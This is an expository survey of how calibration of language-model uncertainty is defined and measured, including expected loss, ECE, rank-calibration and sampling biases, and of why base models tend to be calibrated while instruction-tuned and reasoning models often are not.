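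In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define calibration by the forecasts a reader makes after reading the model's text. The reader gives a probability to each possible answer to some question, such as which disease a patient has. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated. For example, if the reader is a doctor, then among patients for whom the doctor's forecast of a certain disease is 60%, 60% should have it.

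The guarantees of Zhao and colleagues then apply to the reader's decisions. Suppose that leaving the disease untreated has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary treatment has a loss of 3. If the forecast gives a 60% probability of disease, the expected loss is 1.2 with treatment and 6 without it. Both figures are correct on average if the forecasts are calibrated. Another reader with different losses could use the same forecast. Band and colleagues show that the guarantee is weaker if only the most probable answer has a calibrated probability.

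Under this definition, calibration depends on the reader as well as the text. A reader who takes "fairly sure" to mean 95% may be overconfident after reading a note that leaves another reader calibrated.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write such texts. They sampled many paragraphs per topic and had another language model merge them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared in the samples. They trained Llama on these summaries, then used reinforcement learning to reward each text by the logarithm of the probability the resulting forecast assigned to the right answer. This reward is highest on average when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The trained model was much better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

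Wang and Holmes regard their approach as more general, because one can define the loss of a text as the loss from a decision based on it. This works if the question and the decision rule are known when the model writes the text, but whoever writes a case note may not know what the doctor will want to decide.

### When only the order has to be right

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose a weaker standard called rank-calibration. An uncertainty measure is rank-calibrated if answers with lower uncertainty are better on average. They sort answers into bins by uncertainty, then rank the bins by uncertainty and by average quality. The rank-calibration error is the average difference between each bin's two ranks, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1.

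In the example with 100 prompts, the order is right, so the rank-calibration error is 0. Huang and colleagues proved that, for right-or-wrong answers, a single decreasing curve can turn a measure with an error of 0 into a calibrated confidence. Here the curve would map predicted losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 to confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, but finding those values requires marked answers. The rank-calibration error also can't substitute for the ECE, because a confidence score can have any combination of the two errors, each between 0 and 0.5.

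Wang and Holmes point out that expected loss is rank-calibrated whenever actual loss rises with predicted loss, no matter how overconfident the model is. Rank-calibration is therefore enough only for users who just need the order of the losses.

Even the order of the uncertainties may be of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. If half of the answers have low uncertainty and are right 51% of the time, while the rest have higher uncertainty and are right 50% of the time, the rank-calibration error is 0 and the AUROC is 0.505.

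Like the generalised ECE, rank-calibration has the advantage of working with grades. AUROC needs a cut-off to turn each grade into right or wrong, and the choice of cut-off can change the result. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on trivia, likelihood looked worse than other measures at cut-offs below 0.2 and best at cut-offs above 0.8.

The choice of quality score still affects measured calibration. Huang and colleagues asked a chat version of Llama 2 questions about short passages and measured its uncertainty by how much its sampled answers differed in meaning. For the same answers and uncertainties, the rank-calibration error was 0.07 when they graded the answers with a neural similarity score and 0.29 when they used METEOR, a score based on matching words.

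### Too few prompts and too few samples

When the loss is a graded score, prompts rarely have exactly the same predicted loss, so researchers group prompts with similar values into bins. Binning is unavoidable because, as Gopalan and colleagues explain, no finite amount of data is enough to estimate the exact ECE of an arbitrary predictor. Suppose every prediction is a different number close to 0.5. The ECE would be about 0 if the outcomes were like coin tosses, but about 0.5 if each number fully determined its outcome, with half the outcomes 0 and half 1. With only one outcome per number, the data look the same in both cases.

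Binning makes it possible to estimate the ECE but biases the estimate upward. The ECE averages the absolute gaps between predicted and actual loss, so chance differences in separate bins don't cancel out. With 1,000 questions in ten equal bins and error rates around 0.3, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.04 on average.

Noise in the predicted losses adds to this. Suppose that every returned answer has an expected loss of 0.3 under the model, and that 30% of the answers are wrong, so the model is perfectly calibrated. With ten fresh samples per question, the estimated loss will be 0.1 for some questions and 0.5 for others, although 30% of the answers are wrong in every bin. The ECE is then about 0.11 no matter how many questions there are, and it is still about 0.05 with 50 samples per question. This noise makes a model look overconfident where the estimated loss is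 low and underconfident where it is high. Wang and Holmes used ten samples per question and found overconfidence at low predicted losses, so noise may explain part of that overconfidence.

Choosing and scoring a response on the same samples adds further error by biasing the estimated loss downward. For answer agreement, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, call this the "winner's curse", after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize. They correct for it by choosing the most common answer in one set of samples and measuring its share in another.

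Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the system returns the majority answer among five samples. The winner's average share is 0.70 in those five samples and 0.54 in fresh ones. Wang and colleagues treat the share in fresh samples as slightly too low because they want to estimate the top probability, 0.6. But the system returns the less probable answer about 32% of the time, so 0.54 is the right number for judging the answers it returns.

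Wang and colleagues compared the two estimates on three sets of questions with five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They drew 50 responses per question and repeatedly split them into halves for the held-out estimate. The held-out estimate had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. The ECEs ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, so the winner's curse explains little of these models' miscalibration.

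A lower ECE estimate isn't always more accurate. If a model is overconfident, any error that lowers its measured confidence also lowers its ECE. Wang and colleagues show that when the leading answer is moderately ahead of the runner-up, the held-out version can give a lower ECE that is further from the value unlimited samples would give.

The winner's curse also affects the translations in Wang and Holmes, because the same samples are used to choose the best candidate and to estimate its expected loss. An unbiased estimate requires a third set of samples.

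### Errors in the judge and the answer key

In the question-answering experiments of Wang and Holmes, a language-model judge compares the response with other samples to get the predicted loss, and with the answer key to get the actual loss. If the judge makes the same errors in both comparisons, they partly cancel. For example, if it calls 10% of matching answers different and 10% of different answers the same, a predicted loss of 0.1 becomes 0.18 and an actual loss of 0.3 becomes 0.34. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, so the model being tested looks better calibrated than it is. A judge that calls all answers the same would make both losses 0, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated.

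A judge that makes errors in only one of the comparisons can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. This can happen because an answer key often has just a name or a date, while sampled responses are sentences of similar length and style. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of right answers when comparing them with the key but makes no errors when comparing samples. A calibrated model with an expected loss of 0.20 then appears to have an actual loss of 0.28 and looks overconfident.

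A single reference translation can also create a gap between predicted and actual loss, even when no judge makes a mistake. A model's translations may resemble each other more than they resemble the human reference, just because they share a style. The predicted loss is then lower than the actual loss, even if readers would find all the translations equally good. This counts as overconfidence only if the user cares about matching the reference wording.

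The answer key can also be out of date. Wang and Holmes removed trivia questions that GPT-4o flagged as probably having outdated answers, such as questions about who holds a public office. Otherwise, a model that knew the current officeholder would have been marked wrong. Removing these questions didn't affect their main findings.

A judge may also favour some models over others. In the study by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 grouped the responses by meaning and was also one of the five models tested. Checking a sample of judgements by hand for each model and each kind of comparison would show how much such errors matter.

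### Correcting the number with marked answers

If marked answers with a predicted loss of 0.1 have an average loss of 0.2, the obvious correction is to report 0.2 instead. In the example with 100 prompts, changing 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.5, while leaving 0.4 as it is, would bring the generalised ECE to 0 on those prompts. New prompts are needed to test whether the correction works in general.

Two standard correction methods are isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve, and histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the average outcome in its bin. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and with enough data, isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best non-decreasing correction for every suitably bounded loss at once. Users who pay different prices for an expert can therefore use the same corrected prediction. In the same setting, Gopalan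 and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for histogram binning when each bin has the same number of predictions.

Unlike isotonic regression, histogram binning can reverse the order of two predictions. Huang and colleagues used binning to correct GPT-3.5's semantic entropy on a set of open-ended questions, which lowered its rank-calibration error from 0.18 to 0.08.

Neither method changes the response. In the earlier example with three answers, the predicted loss of 0.6 was already correct, so after recalibration the system would still return the answer that is right 40% of the time. Finding the answer that is right 60% of the time requires correcting the probabilities of the individual answers, as Zhao and colleagues' algorithm does for fixed classes.

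Recalibration also changes what the Bayes risk means. Before recalibration, it is subjective in that it follows from the model's own probabilities and the user's loss. Afterwards, it is an estimate of the loss from the model's responses on prompts like those whose answers were marked. This fits Wang and Holmes's premise that the model's probabilities are the best belief only without further evidence, such as marked answers. The corrected number can still be the user's own belief, but it no longer describes the model's belief alone.

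Calibration also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that half of the prompts with a predicted loss of 0.1 are trivia, with an actual loss of 0.1, and half are legal questions, with an actual loss of 0.3. Correcting the prediction to 0.2 makes it right on average, but too high for trivia and too low for legal questions. A lawyer who relies on it will incur, on average, a loss 50% higher than predicted. Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-Group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Text Generation*, found that using information about subgroups consistently improved calibration within them while keeping the guarantees for the whole dataset. However, each subgroup needs enough marked answers, and someone has to decide in advance which subgroups matter.

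## Why agreement between samples is calibrated in some models and not in others

Some models are calibrated without correction, at least on questions with short answers. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that a base model's most common answer is right about as often as it appears among the samples, although nobody trains base models for this. They also found that many tuned models are not calibrated in this way, and proposed a mechanism to explain both results.

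Since that share is one minus the Bayes risk under 0–1 loss, their experiments test whether expected 0–1 loss is calibrated.

### How training could produce calibration

Developers train a base model to give existing text a high probability. For a prompt $x$ that continues with the string $y$, the training loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Let $a(y)$ be the answer that $y$ gives, and let $\pi_x(a)$ be the total probability of all strings that give answer $a$. The loss then splits into two parts:

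$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log \pi_x(a(y)) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, a(y)).$$

The first part depends only on the answer, and the second on its wording. A model can therefore lower the first part without changing the second by scaling the probabilities of all wordings of an answer by the same factor.

Suppose the model gives its top answer a share of 0.7 on a large group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the share to 0.6 raises the loss by $\log(0.7/0.6) = 0.154$ nats when the top answer is right and lowers it by $\log(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$ nats when the top answer is wrong. On average, the loss falls by $0.4 \times 0.288 - 0.6 \times 0.154 = 0.023$ nats per question. If the top answer had been right 70% of the time, no change to the share would have reduced the average loss.

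Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Write $\hat a_x$ for the most probable answer and $c(x) = \pi_x(\hat a_x)$ for its share. A shift is a rule $\tau$ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each possible share, and it changes the model to

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tau(c(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{a(y) = \hat a_x\}\big).$$

A positive $\tau$ makes the top answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. The theorem is that the following two statements are equivalent:

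$$\Pr\big(a(y) = \hat a_x \mid c(x) = c\big) = c \ \text{ for every } c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\tau(y \mid x)] \ \text{ for every } \tau.$$

The share of samples that give the top answer is calibrated exactly when no rule for raising or lowering that answer's probability based on its share would reduce the average loss.

An approximate version also holds. If $E$ is the calibration error and $D$ is the largest reduction in loss that shifts of limited size can achieve, their general bounds give $2E^2 \le D \le 4E$ for this loss. In the example, $E$ is 0.1 and the loss reduction of 0.023 is just above the lower bound of 0.02. Closing a gap of 0.01 would reduce the loss by only about 0.0002 nats, so training puts very little pressure on the model to correct small errors.

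### Shifting probability one token at a time

A language model has no direct way to scale whole strings, because it chooses one token at a time. To carry out a shift, it must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

and rescale the results to sum to one. Here $g$ is the chance that the response will end up giving the top answer if it continues with that token.

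In the question about Australia's capital, Canberra has a share of 0.7. The model can't tell which of its top answers are wrong, so the correction from 0.7 to 0.6 applies to this question too. This correction requires $e^{\tau} = 0.643$. Suppose there are three possible first tokens.

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in Canberra ($g$) | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
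| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Sentences that begin with "The" still have a probability of 0.50, but applying the same rule to their later tokens reduces Canberra's share of them from 0.7 to 0.6. Canberra's total is then $0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.6 = 0.60$.

The model can do this only if it has the numbers in the third column. Before it writes "The", it has to encode how often its own sentences with that opening go on to name Canberra, but it doesn't need to encode whether Canberra is right.

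### Which steps are proved

Only the equivalence between calibration and the absence of helpful shifts has a full proof. The rest of the argument has two more steps.

The first assumption, which comes from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), is that training removes every gain that is easy to learn. Their paper concerns proper losses, which are lowest on average when a predictor reports the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* shows that a predictor is close to calibrated if simple adjustments to its outputs can't reduce such a loss by much, and argues that well-trained networks plausibly meet this condition. Nakkiran and colleagues also cite a proof that minimising the loss over slightly larger networks removes any gain that smaller networks could represent. Real training doesn't find the exact minimum, so this proof only partly supports the assumption.

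The second step is that shifts are easy to learn for a model that can predict its own answers. The formula for the factor shows that such a model needs only a small extra circuit to represent a shift. The proof does not establish whether ordinary training would find that circuit.

The resulting conjecture is that a base model's top share is calibrated if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. The conjecture does not extend to the shares of the other answers. Calibrating those would require a different correction for every possible combination of shares, and there are far too many combinations to learn.

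Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new data starts to rise, while developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why some image classifiers are badly overconfident and the base language models they tested are not.

The questions and answers must also resemble the text the model learned from. If a misconception is common in that text, the model can match the text perfectly and still be confidently wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

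### Three predictions

The first prediction is that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, whether in one word or a full sentence. A model can often predict which answer it is likely to give, even when it can't predict how it will phrase that answer.

Second, reward-based tuning can break this calibration because it pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one as an incentive to guess when uncertain. Supervised tuning on example answers uses the same loss as the original training, so the theory still applies to it.

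Third, step-by-step reasoning can also make agreement between samples miscalibrated. On a hard mathematics problem, a model can't predict its final answer until it has done the working, so at the first token it can't identify which openings lead to its most common answer.

The theory gives conditions under which a model should be calibrated, but it doesn't rule out calibration elsewhere. A miscalibrated base model that answers familiar questions directly would therefore count against the theory, but a calibrated tuned model would not.

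### Results for base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems (the school-level GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they showed the model five worked examples and drew 50 responses at temperature 1. Depending on the examples, the model gave only an answer, answered in a sentence or, for mathematics, reasoned before answering.

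Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the phrasing made little difference. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The table gives the smooth ECE of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct.

| Model | Base, answer only | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, answer only | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
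|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 are possible only if a model gives almost the same answer every time and is right on about 5% of the problems. Formatting may be partly responsible for these errors. Some models, especially Qwen's, reasoned even when the prompt asked for a bare answer, and the researchers discarded answer-only responses longer than 15 characters, so the remaining responses may not be typical of those models. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences don't have this problem and are still about twenty times those of the base models.

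The tuned models were best calibrated when they reasoned, which seems to conflict with the third prediction. One reason is that reasoning makes a model right more often, which limits how overconfident it can be. The share of samples that agree can't exceed 1, so an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate.

Larger base models weren't better calibrated. For direct answers, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size, but they measured confidence by the probability of a single answer token.

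These results hold for a temperature of 1, and a lower temperature could make the same models overconfident. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) criticises setting the temperature by a rule of thumb and recommends fitting it instead.

### Which kind of tuning does the damage

Most base and tuned models differ in several ways at once. To isolate the effect of the kind of tuning, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version tuned on example conversations, and that tuned version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Wang and Holmes also followed one model through its tuning, which avoids mistaking differences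 between model families for effects of tuning.

The DPO version was badly miscalibrated. The base and supervised versions were both better, as the theory predicts, but this comparison covers only one model family. In the preprint's abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the miscalibration to reinforcement-learning instruction tuning. In the published version (ICLR 2026), they refer more generally to "instruction-tuning procedures".

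Some evidence supports the broader wording. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models to produce answers with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. They also measured the total variation distance between OLMo-2's answers and the target distribution at each stage of the model's tuning. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

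| OLMo-2 after | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| base training | 0.236 |
| supervised tuning | 0.321 |
| preference tuning (DPO) | 0.411 |
| reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Supervised tuning accounts for about 40% of the total increase. Extra training by itself doesn't seem to be the cause. A Qwen model trained on trillions of further tokens of ordinary text and code matched the targets slightly better than its base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version matched them worse (0.540).

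This experiment measures whether a model can follow an instruction to vary its answers, which is different from whether the share of samples giving an answer matches how often that answer is correct. The result also doesn't contradict the theorem, because supervised tuning trains a model to match the tuning examples. If those usually give one confident answer per prompt, the model can fit them well and still become less varied on other prompts. But the result suggests that avoiding reward-based tuning won't always keep samples usable as a measure of the model's belief.

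Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions that it failed to sample from. Across five tasks, its descriptions were within 0.03 of the target on average, while its samples were off by 0.52. But the targets were in the prompt, so this result is not evidence that a tuned model can state how likely its own answers are to be right.

Later work supports the prediction about rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more confident and more overconfident during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They were already poorly calibrated on mathematics before this training, with ECEs above 0.3.

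Overconfidence of this kind can make high agreement a poor sign that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a tuned model, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of the model's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Some of the agreement in that study seems to have been on a position in the list of options. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, points out that shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of majority answers from 0.50 to 0.29.

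### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

Base models that reason are miscalibrated in the opposite direction, with a Bayes risk higher than their actual loss. On school mathematics, their most common answer is almost always right, even though many samples disagree with it. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and the failed attempts make different mistakes and end in different numbers. Among 50 attempts, the right answer is then nearly certain to be the most common. Its share is about 0.6, so the Bayes risk is about 0.4, while the actual loss is close to 0.

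The model would also be underconfident if it returned a random response. Under its own probabilities, a right response has an expected loss of 0.4 and a wrong one nearly 1, which averages to about 0.64, but the actual average loss is 0.4.

The model could lower its training loss by making its most common answer more probable. On this account, it fails to do so because it would have to predict from the first words of the working which attempts will reach that answer. Base models with the same weights were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the difficulty doesn't come from the mathematics itself.

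Tuned models that reason were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones. Their wrong answers may vary less than those of base models. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can reason or answer directly with the same weights, and drew eight responses per problem at temperature 0.6. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong responses to the same problem give the same answer. If three of four wrong responses give 12 and the other gives 15, that chance is one half.

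Reasoning increased it in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The two modes fail on different problems, which could have distorted the comparison. But when the comparison included only problems where both modes made errors, the increase still appeared in all nine combinations that had enough of these problems.

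When wrong answers coincide, they can win the vote by a large margin, making the model look confident on a problem it gets wrong. Reasoning also reduced the number of such problems. Averaged over the ten combinations, the proportion of problems on which fewer than half the responses were right fell from 37% to 14%. The combined effect could therefore improve or worsen calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that answer agreement was well calibrated in tuned and reasoning models on long scientific questions.

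### Predicting calibration without marked answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested directly whether a model can predict its own answers, an ability on which calibration may depend. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K problem and kept only the final answers. They then trained the model to produce those answers straight from the question, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A model that normally reasons first must therefore predict the answer its reasoning would have reached, without writing the reasoning out.

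The adapted model's score on 2,000 further problems was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution over answers and the original model's. This divergence is the adapted model's average log loss on the original model's answers, minus the original model's semantic entropy. The method needs no answer key because neither term depends on the correct answer.

They applied this probe to five Qwen2.5 base models, using all three response styles. Models were well calibrated when the probe could predict their answers in advance. The distance and the calibration error were both large only in responses with reasoning and in full-sentence responses from the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

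This is a small test, with 15 points from one model family and one dataset. Most of the correlation may come from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which was predictable without a probe. The result for the smallest model is more informative, because its response style alone would have suggested good calibration and the probe correctly indicated otherwise. A tuned model could also pass the probe and still be overconfident. For example, a model that always answers "Sydney" is very easy to predict, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated if rewards have shaped its probabilities.

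### What graded losses would require

The theory and experiments so far cover answers that are either the same or different. Translations and summaries need a loss with values in between. Nakkiran and colleagues prove their theorem for any family of shifts, and although they don't apply it to graded task losses, a suitable family is easy to find. Let each string's shift depend on its loss against the minimum-Bayes-risk response $\hat y_x$:

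$$p_\tau(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tau(R(x))\; r(\hat y_x, y)\big).$$

If a model expects too little loss, a positive $\tau$ helps by moving probability towards texts that are further from its best response. By the general theorem, no such shift lowers the training loss exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(R(x))\,\big(r(\hat y_x, y) - R(x)\big)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

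This is the same as requiring a generalised ECE of 0. The proved part of the argument therefore carries over in full.

The other steps are harder with a graded loss. The factor for each token is then the average of $\exp(\tau\, r(\hat y_x, y))$ over all possible continuations, which depends on the whole distribution of the future loss, whereas with 0–1 loss it depends only on the probability of reaching the top answer. Suppose one opening of a translation always leads to a loss of 0.3, and another leads to 0 or 0.6 with equal probability. For $\tau = 1$ the factors are 1.35 and 1.41, although the expected losses are equal. For $\tau = 0.1$ both are 1.03, so a model that only has to make small corrections could use the expected loss alone.

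Even this may be hard to predict, because before writing the first word of a summary, the model would need to estimate roughly how far the finished text will be from the best of its possible summaries. That seems feasible for a one-line translation with two plausible readings. In a long summary, the loss may depend on choices made late in the text, much as the answer to a mathematics problem depends on the working. If so, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration.

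One could test this, following the probe, by training an adapted model to predict, from the prompt alone, the losses of the original model's samples against its best response, and checking whether better predictions correlate with lower generalised ECE. The reference texts would also have to resemble the base model's training data, because a difference in style alone can make predicted loss differ from actual loss.

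## Whether expected loss is better calibrated than stated or token-based confidence

Early studies disagreed about which confidence measure to trust. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could judge their own answers fairly well through P(True). Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) then reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that instruction-tuned models' stated probabilities were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Tuning seemed to have made the token probabilities less well calibrated, so asking the model looked like the better method. Wang and Holmes objected that calibration for the task matters more than calibration at the token level, and repeated part of the comparison using expected loss.

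### Five sets of short questions

They drew 1,000 questions from each of five datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), questions people typed into a search engine (NQOpen), science exam questions (SciQ), questions about a passage within a conversation (CoQA), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models came from four 2024 families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Each model answered in a single line at temperature 1.

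The system returned one random response per question. GPT-4o-mini compared that response with ten samples to get the expected utility and with the answer key to get the actual utility.

Expected loss was compared with two measures that involve asking the model about its own answer. For stated confidence, the model answered and then gave a probability in a second step. For P(True), the prompt included other answers the model had sampled, as Kadavath and colleagues recommend. Expected loss had the lowest ECE on every dataset except TruthfulQA.

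The exception probably occurs because samples can agree on a popular misconception. Asking the model whether the answer is true may lead it to identify the belief as a myth.

In the reliability diagrams for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all three methods could be overconfident on answers with low uncertainty. Stated confidence and P(True) could also be underconfident on answers with high uncertainty.

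Wang and Holmes also compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning. Tian and colleagues had found that tuning raised the ECE of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2 on three datasets. For Llama, the ECE of expected loss rose much less, except on TruthfulQA, the only dataset where tuning clearly improved the answers. Tuning often improved calibration for Google's Gemma 2 27B. On trivia and science questions, the tuned version's answers seemed to vary about as much as the base version's, but they were generally better.

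Wang and Holmes conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the damage from tuning. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in more than the measure. Llama 3.1 didn't exist in 2023, so newer tuning methods could explain part of the difference.

Nakkiran and colleagues found far more damage to calibration, but their worst cases were mathematics problems that the tuned models almost always got wrong. Overconfidence can harm calibration less when a model gets most questions right.

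After tuning, selective answering also stayed about as good or improved. Wang and Holmes measured this by rejecting more and more of the most uncertain answers and averaging the accuracy of the rest. Unlike the PRR, this average rises when a model gets more answers right, so it can improve even if the ranking of answers by uncertainty doesn't.

### Long answers to scientific questions

Müller and colleagues ran a similar comparison on long answers. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 open-weight instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven datasets of science and mathematics questions. Responses averaged 286 tokens on simple word problems and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where reasoning models averaged more than 4,000. All the methods scored the same stored responses, so sampling can't account for the differences between them.

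They compared answer agreement over ten samples with stated confidence, P(True) and claim-conditioned probability. Claim-conditioned probability uses a language model to identify which likely alternatives to each token would keep the meaning and which would contradict it. Each token's confidence reflects how much probability goes to alternatives that keep the meaning, and these token confidences are multiplied to give the confidence in the whole response.

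Only answer agreement tracked accuracy across models and datasets. The other methods failed for different reasons:

- Stated confidence took only a few values, nearly all of them high, and had no clear relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models.
- P(True) was close to 1 for many models, whether the answer was right or wrong.
- Claim-conditioned probability was close to 0 for almost every long response. A thousand tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each have a product of about 0.00004.

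OpenAI's gpt-oss models were a partial exception. Their stated confidence was more closely related to accuracy on GPQA and on SciBench, a set of university-level calculation problems.

In a separate experiment with up to 20 models, including base models, Müller and colleagues measured the probability of the answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, but Mistral's did not. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept it spread out. They observed that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early.

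After a long chain of reasoning, the probability a model assigns to an answer letter may mostly reflect whether the letter matches the reasoning. If the model has just written that the answer must be C, the letter C is nearly certain to follow, even if the reasoning is wrong.

Müller and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and argue that varying it would have added little, because temperature mainly changes how much responses vary. This argument is reasonable for stated confidence but not for answer agreement, which measures how much responses vary. Their result for agreement therefore holds only at the temperature they used.

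### Correlation across bins and calibration error

Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuning and reasoning often break the calibration of agreement, which seems to contradict the finding that agreement works in tuned and reasoning models. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured.

Nakkiran and colleagues report calibration error, whereas Müller and colleagues mainly report the correlation between a bin's confidence and its accuracy. If accuracy is exactly half the confidence in every bin, the correlation is 1, even though answers with 90% confidence are right only 45% of the time. Every non-empty bin also counts equally, whether it contains five answers or five thousand. If only two bins contain answers and their accuracies differ, the correlation is always 1 or −1.

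A nearly constant score can have a low ECE, so Müller and colleagues report calibration plots alongside ECE. But the way they scored answers affects the plots as well as the correlations.

Nakkiran and colleagues score only the most common answer to each question, whereas Müller and colleagues score every response. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues also ask about each option separately, so each response judges one option right or wrong. If eight of ten responses call an option right, those eight have an agreement of 0.8 and the other two have 0.2, and the two must be incorrect whenever the eight are correct.

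This produces a high correlation almost automatically. Suppose the majority is right 80% of the time, no matter how large it is. Responses in the majority then have an accuracy of 0.8 at every level of agreement from 0.6 to 1.0, and responses in the minority 0.2 at every level from 0.1 to 0.4. If even splits have an accuracy of 0.5, the correlation across bins is 0.90, even though the size of the majority is unrelated to its accuracy. If most judgements are unanimous, the ECE is about 0.2.

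Scoring options separately also makes confident mistakes look less serious. Suppose a model always chooses the same wrong option out of four. It makes two wrong judgements, by accepting that option and rejecting the right one, but it correctly rejects the other two. If a model always repeats its answer to each question and is wrong on 40% of questions, its ECE is 0.40 when researchers score its chosen answers and 0.20 when they score its separate judgements.

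A smaller problem is that the study counts each response as agreeing with itself, since its agreement values run from 0.1 to 1.0, although the formula in the appendix excludes self-agreement. Including it raises the average agreement to 0.55 for an answer with a true share of 0.5.

Both studies also tested responses with written-out reasoning. Müller and colleagues tested only this style, and the tuned Qwen3 models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study were best calibrated when they used it.

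Results are less encouraging for newer commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for which Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that answer agreement had an ECE of at least 0.17. The long-answer study is therefore good evidence that answers with more agreement are right more often, but weaker evidence that 80% agreement means an 80% chance of being right.

### Stated confidence and difficulty

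Stated confidence can be more informative than it was in the long-answer study. For the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for probabilities on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 59%, but mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

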